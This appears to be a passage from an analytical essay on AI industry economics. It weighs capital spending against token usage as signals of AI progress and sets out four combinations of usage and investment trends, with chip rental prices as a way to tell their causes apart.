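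Clear signs of this are hard to find in the figures. Capital spending has stayed close to an exponential trend since 2023, although AI capabilities have improved in bursts. Such smooth growth could mean that long construction times and limited supplies of chips and power affect spending more than news about particular models does. Companies also give mostly commercial reasons for their spending. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald counts how often these companies mention superintelligence when they report results, and found no mentions by Amazon or Google.

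Alphabet's growth of 114% in a year is well above the trend and might reflect something Google knows about its next models. But it could equally reflect its backlog of orders, many of which come from other companies.

The best reason to watch capital spending is that it gives earlier warning than usage does. In October 2026, for example, Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders are likely to reach a combined $1 trillion that year. Token counts can't provide such direct evidence about 2027. Anyone forecasting how much computing will be available for training and research needs this information even if the demand forecasts behind the spending prove wrong, because the chips will still exist.

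### Four combinations of use and investment

Usage and capital spending are more informative together than separately. In the table, "flat" means little or no growth, which would be a sharp change for both.

| | Investment rises | Investment is flat |
|---|---|---|
| **Use rises** | Demand is supporting the buildout, or new chips are releasing demand that had to wait | Each chip is serving more use, or something is preventing companies from building |
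| **Use is flat** | Companies have built too much, or are using the new chips for research | Customers have run out of worthwhile uses at current prices, or money has run short |

Usage and capital spending both rose for most of 2026. This suggests that companies were right to build in 2024 and 2025, when they ordered many of the chips now in use. It is weaker evidence about the orders they are placing now. When chips are scarce, new investment also causes some of the growth in usage, so the two signals aren't independent.

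**Use rises and investment is flat.** Use could keep growing for some time because companies would still be adding chips. Suppose a company has been increasing its spending by 70% a year, while the computing it gets per dollar of chips has risen 30% a year. If it then holds its spending constant and retires no chips, its total computing still grows by about 71% in the first year and 54% in the second. More efficient software could raise use further. This combination could therefore appear early in a takeoff driven by better software, but also if banks stopped lending or power companies couldn't connect new data centres. Falling chip rental prices would point to efficiency, while rising prices would point to obstacles like these.

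**Use is flat and investment rises.** This would look like the start of a crash, with companies adding chips that customers don't want. It could also mean that AI companies were moving computing into research because their own models had become good at it. Chip rental prices would help distinguish these cases too, because overbuilding leaves servers idle and lowers prices, while research demand keeps them high. Figures for the chip-hours used in R&D would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish them.

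**If usage and capital spending are both flat**, the simplest explanation would be that AI had become a mature business at its current level of ability. Models might still be improving, since a company can have a much better model than its customers are using, and customers can take years to reorganise their work around one. Which flattened first would help show the cause. A credit squeeze would stop new building first, while usage kept growing on chips already delivered. If customers lost interest, usage would stall first, and investment would continue for a while because companies had already signed contracts.
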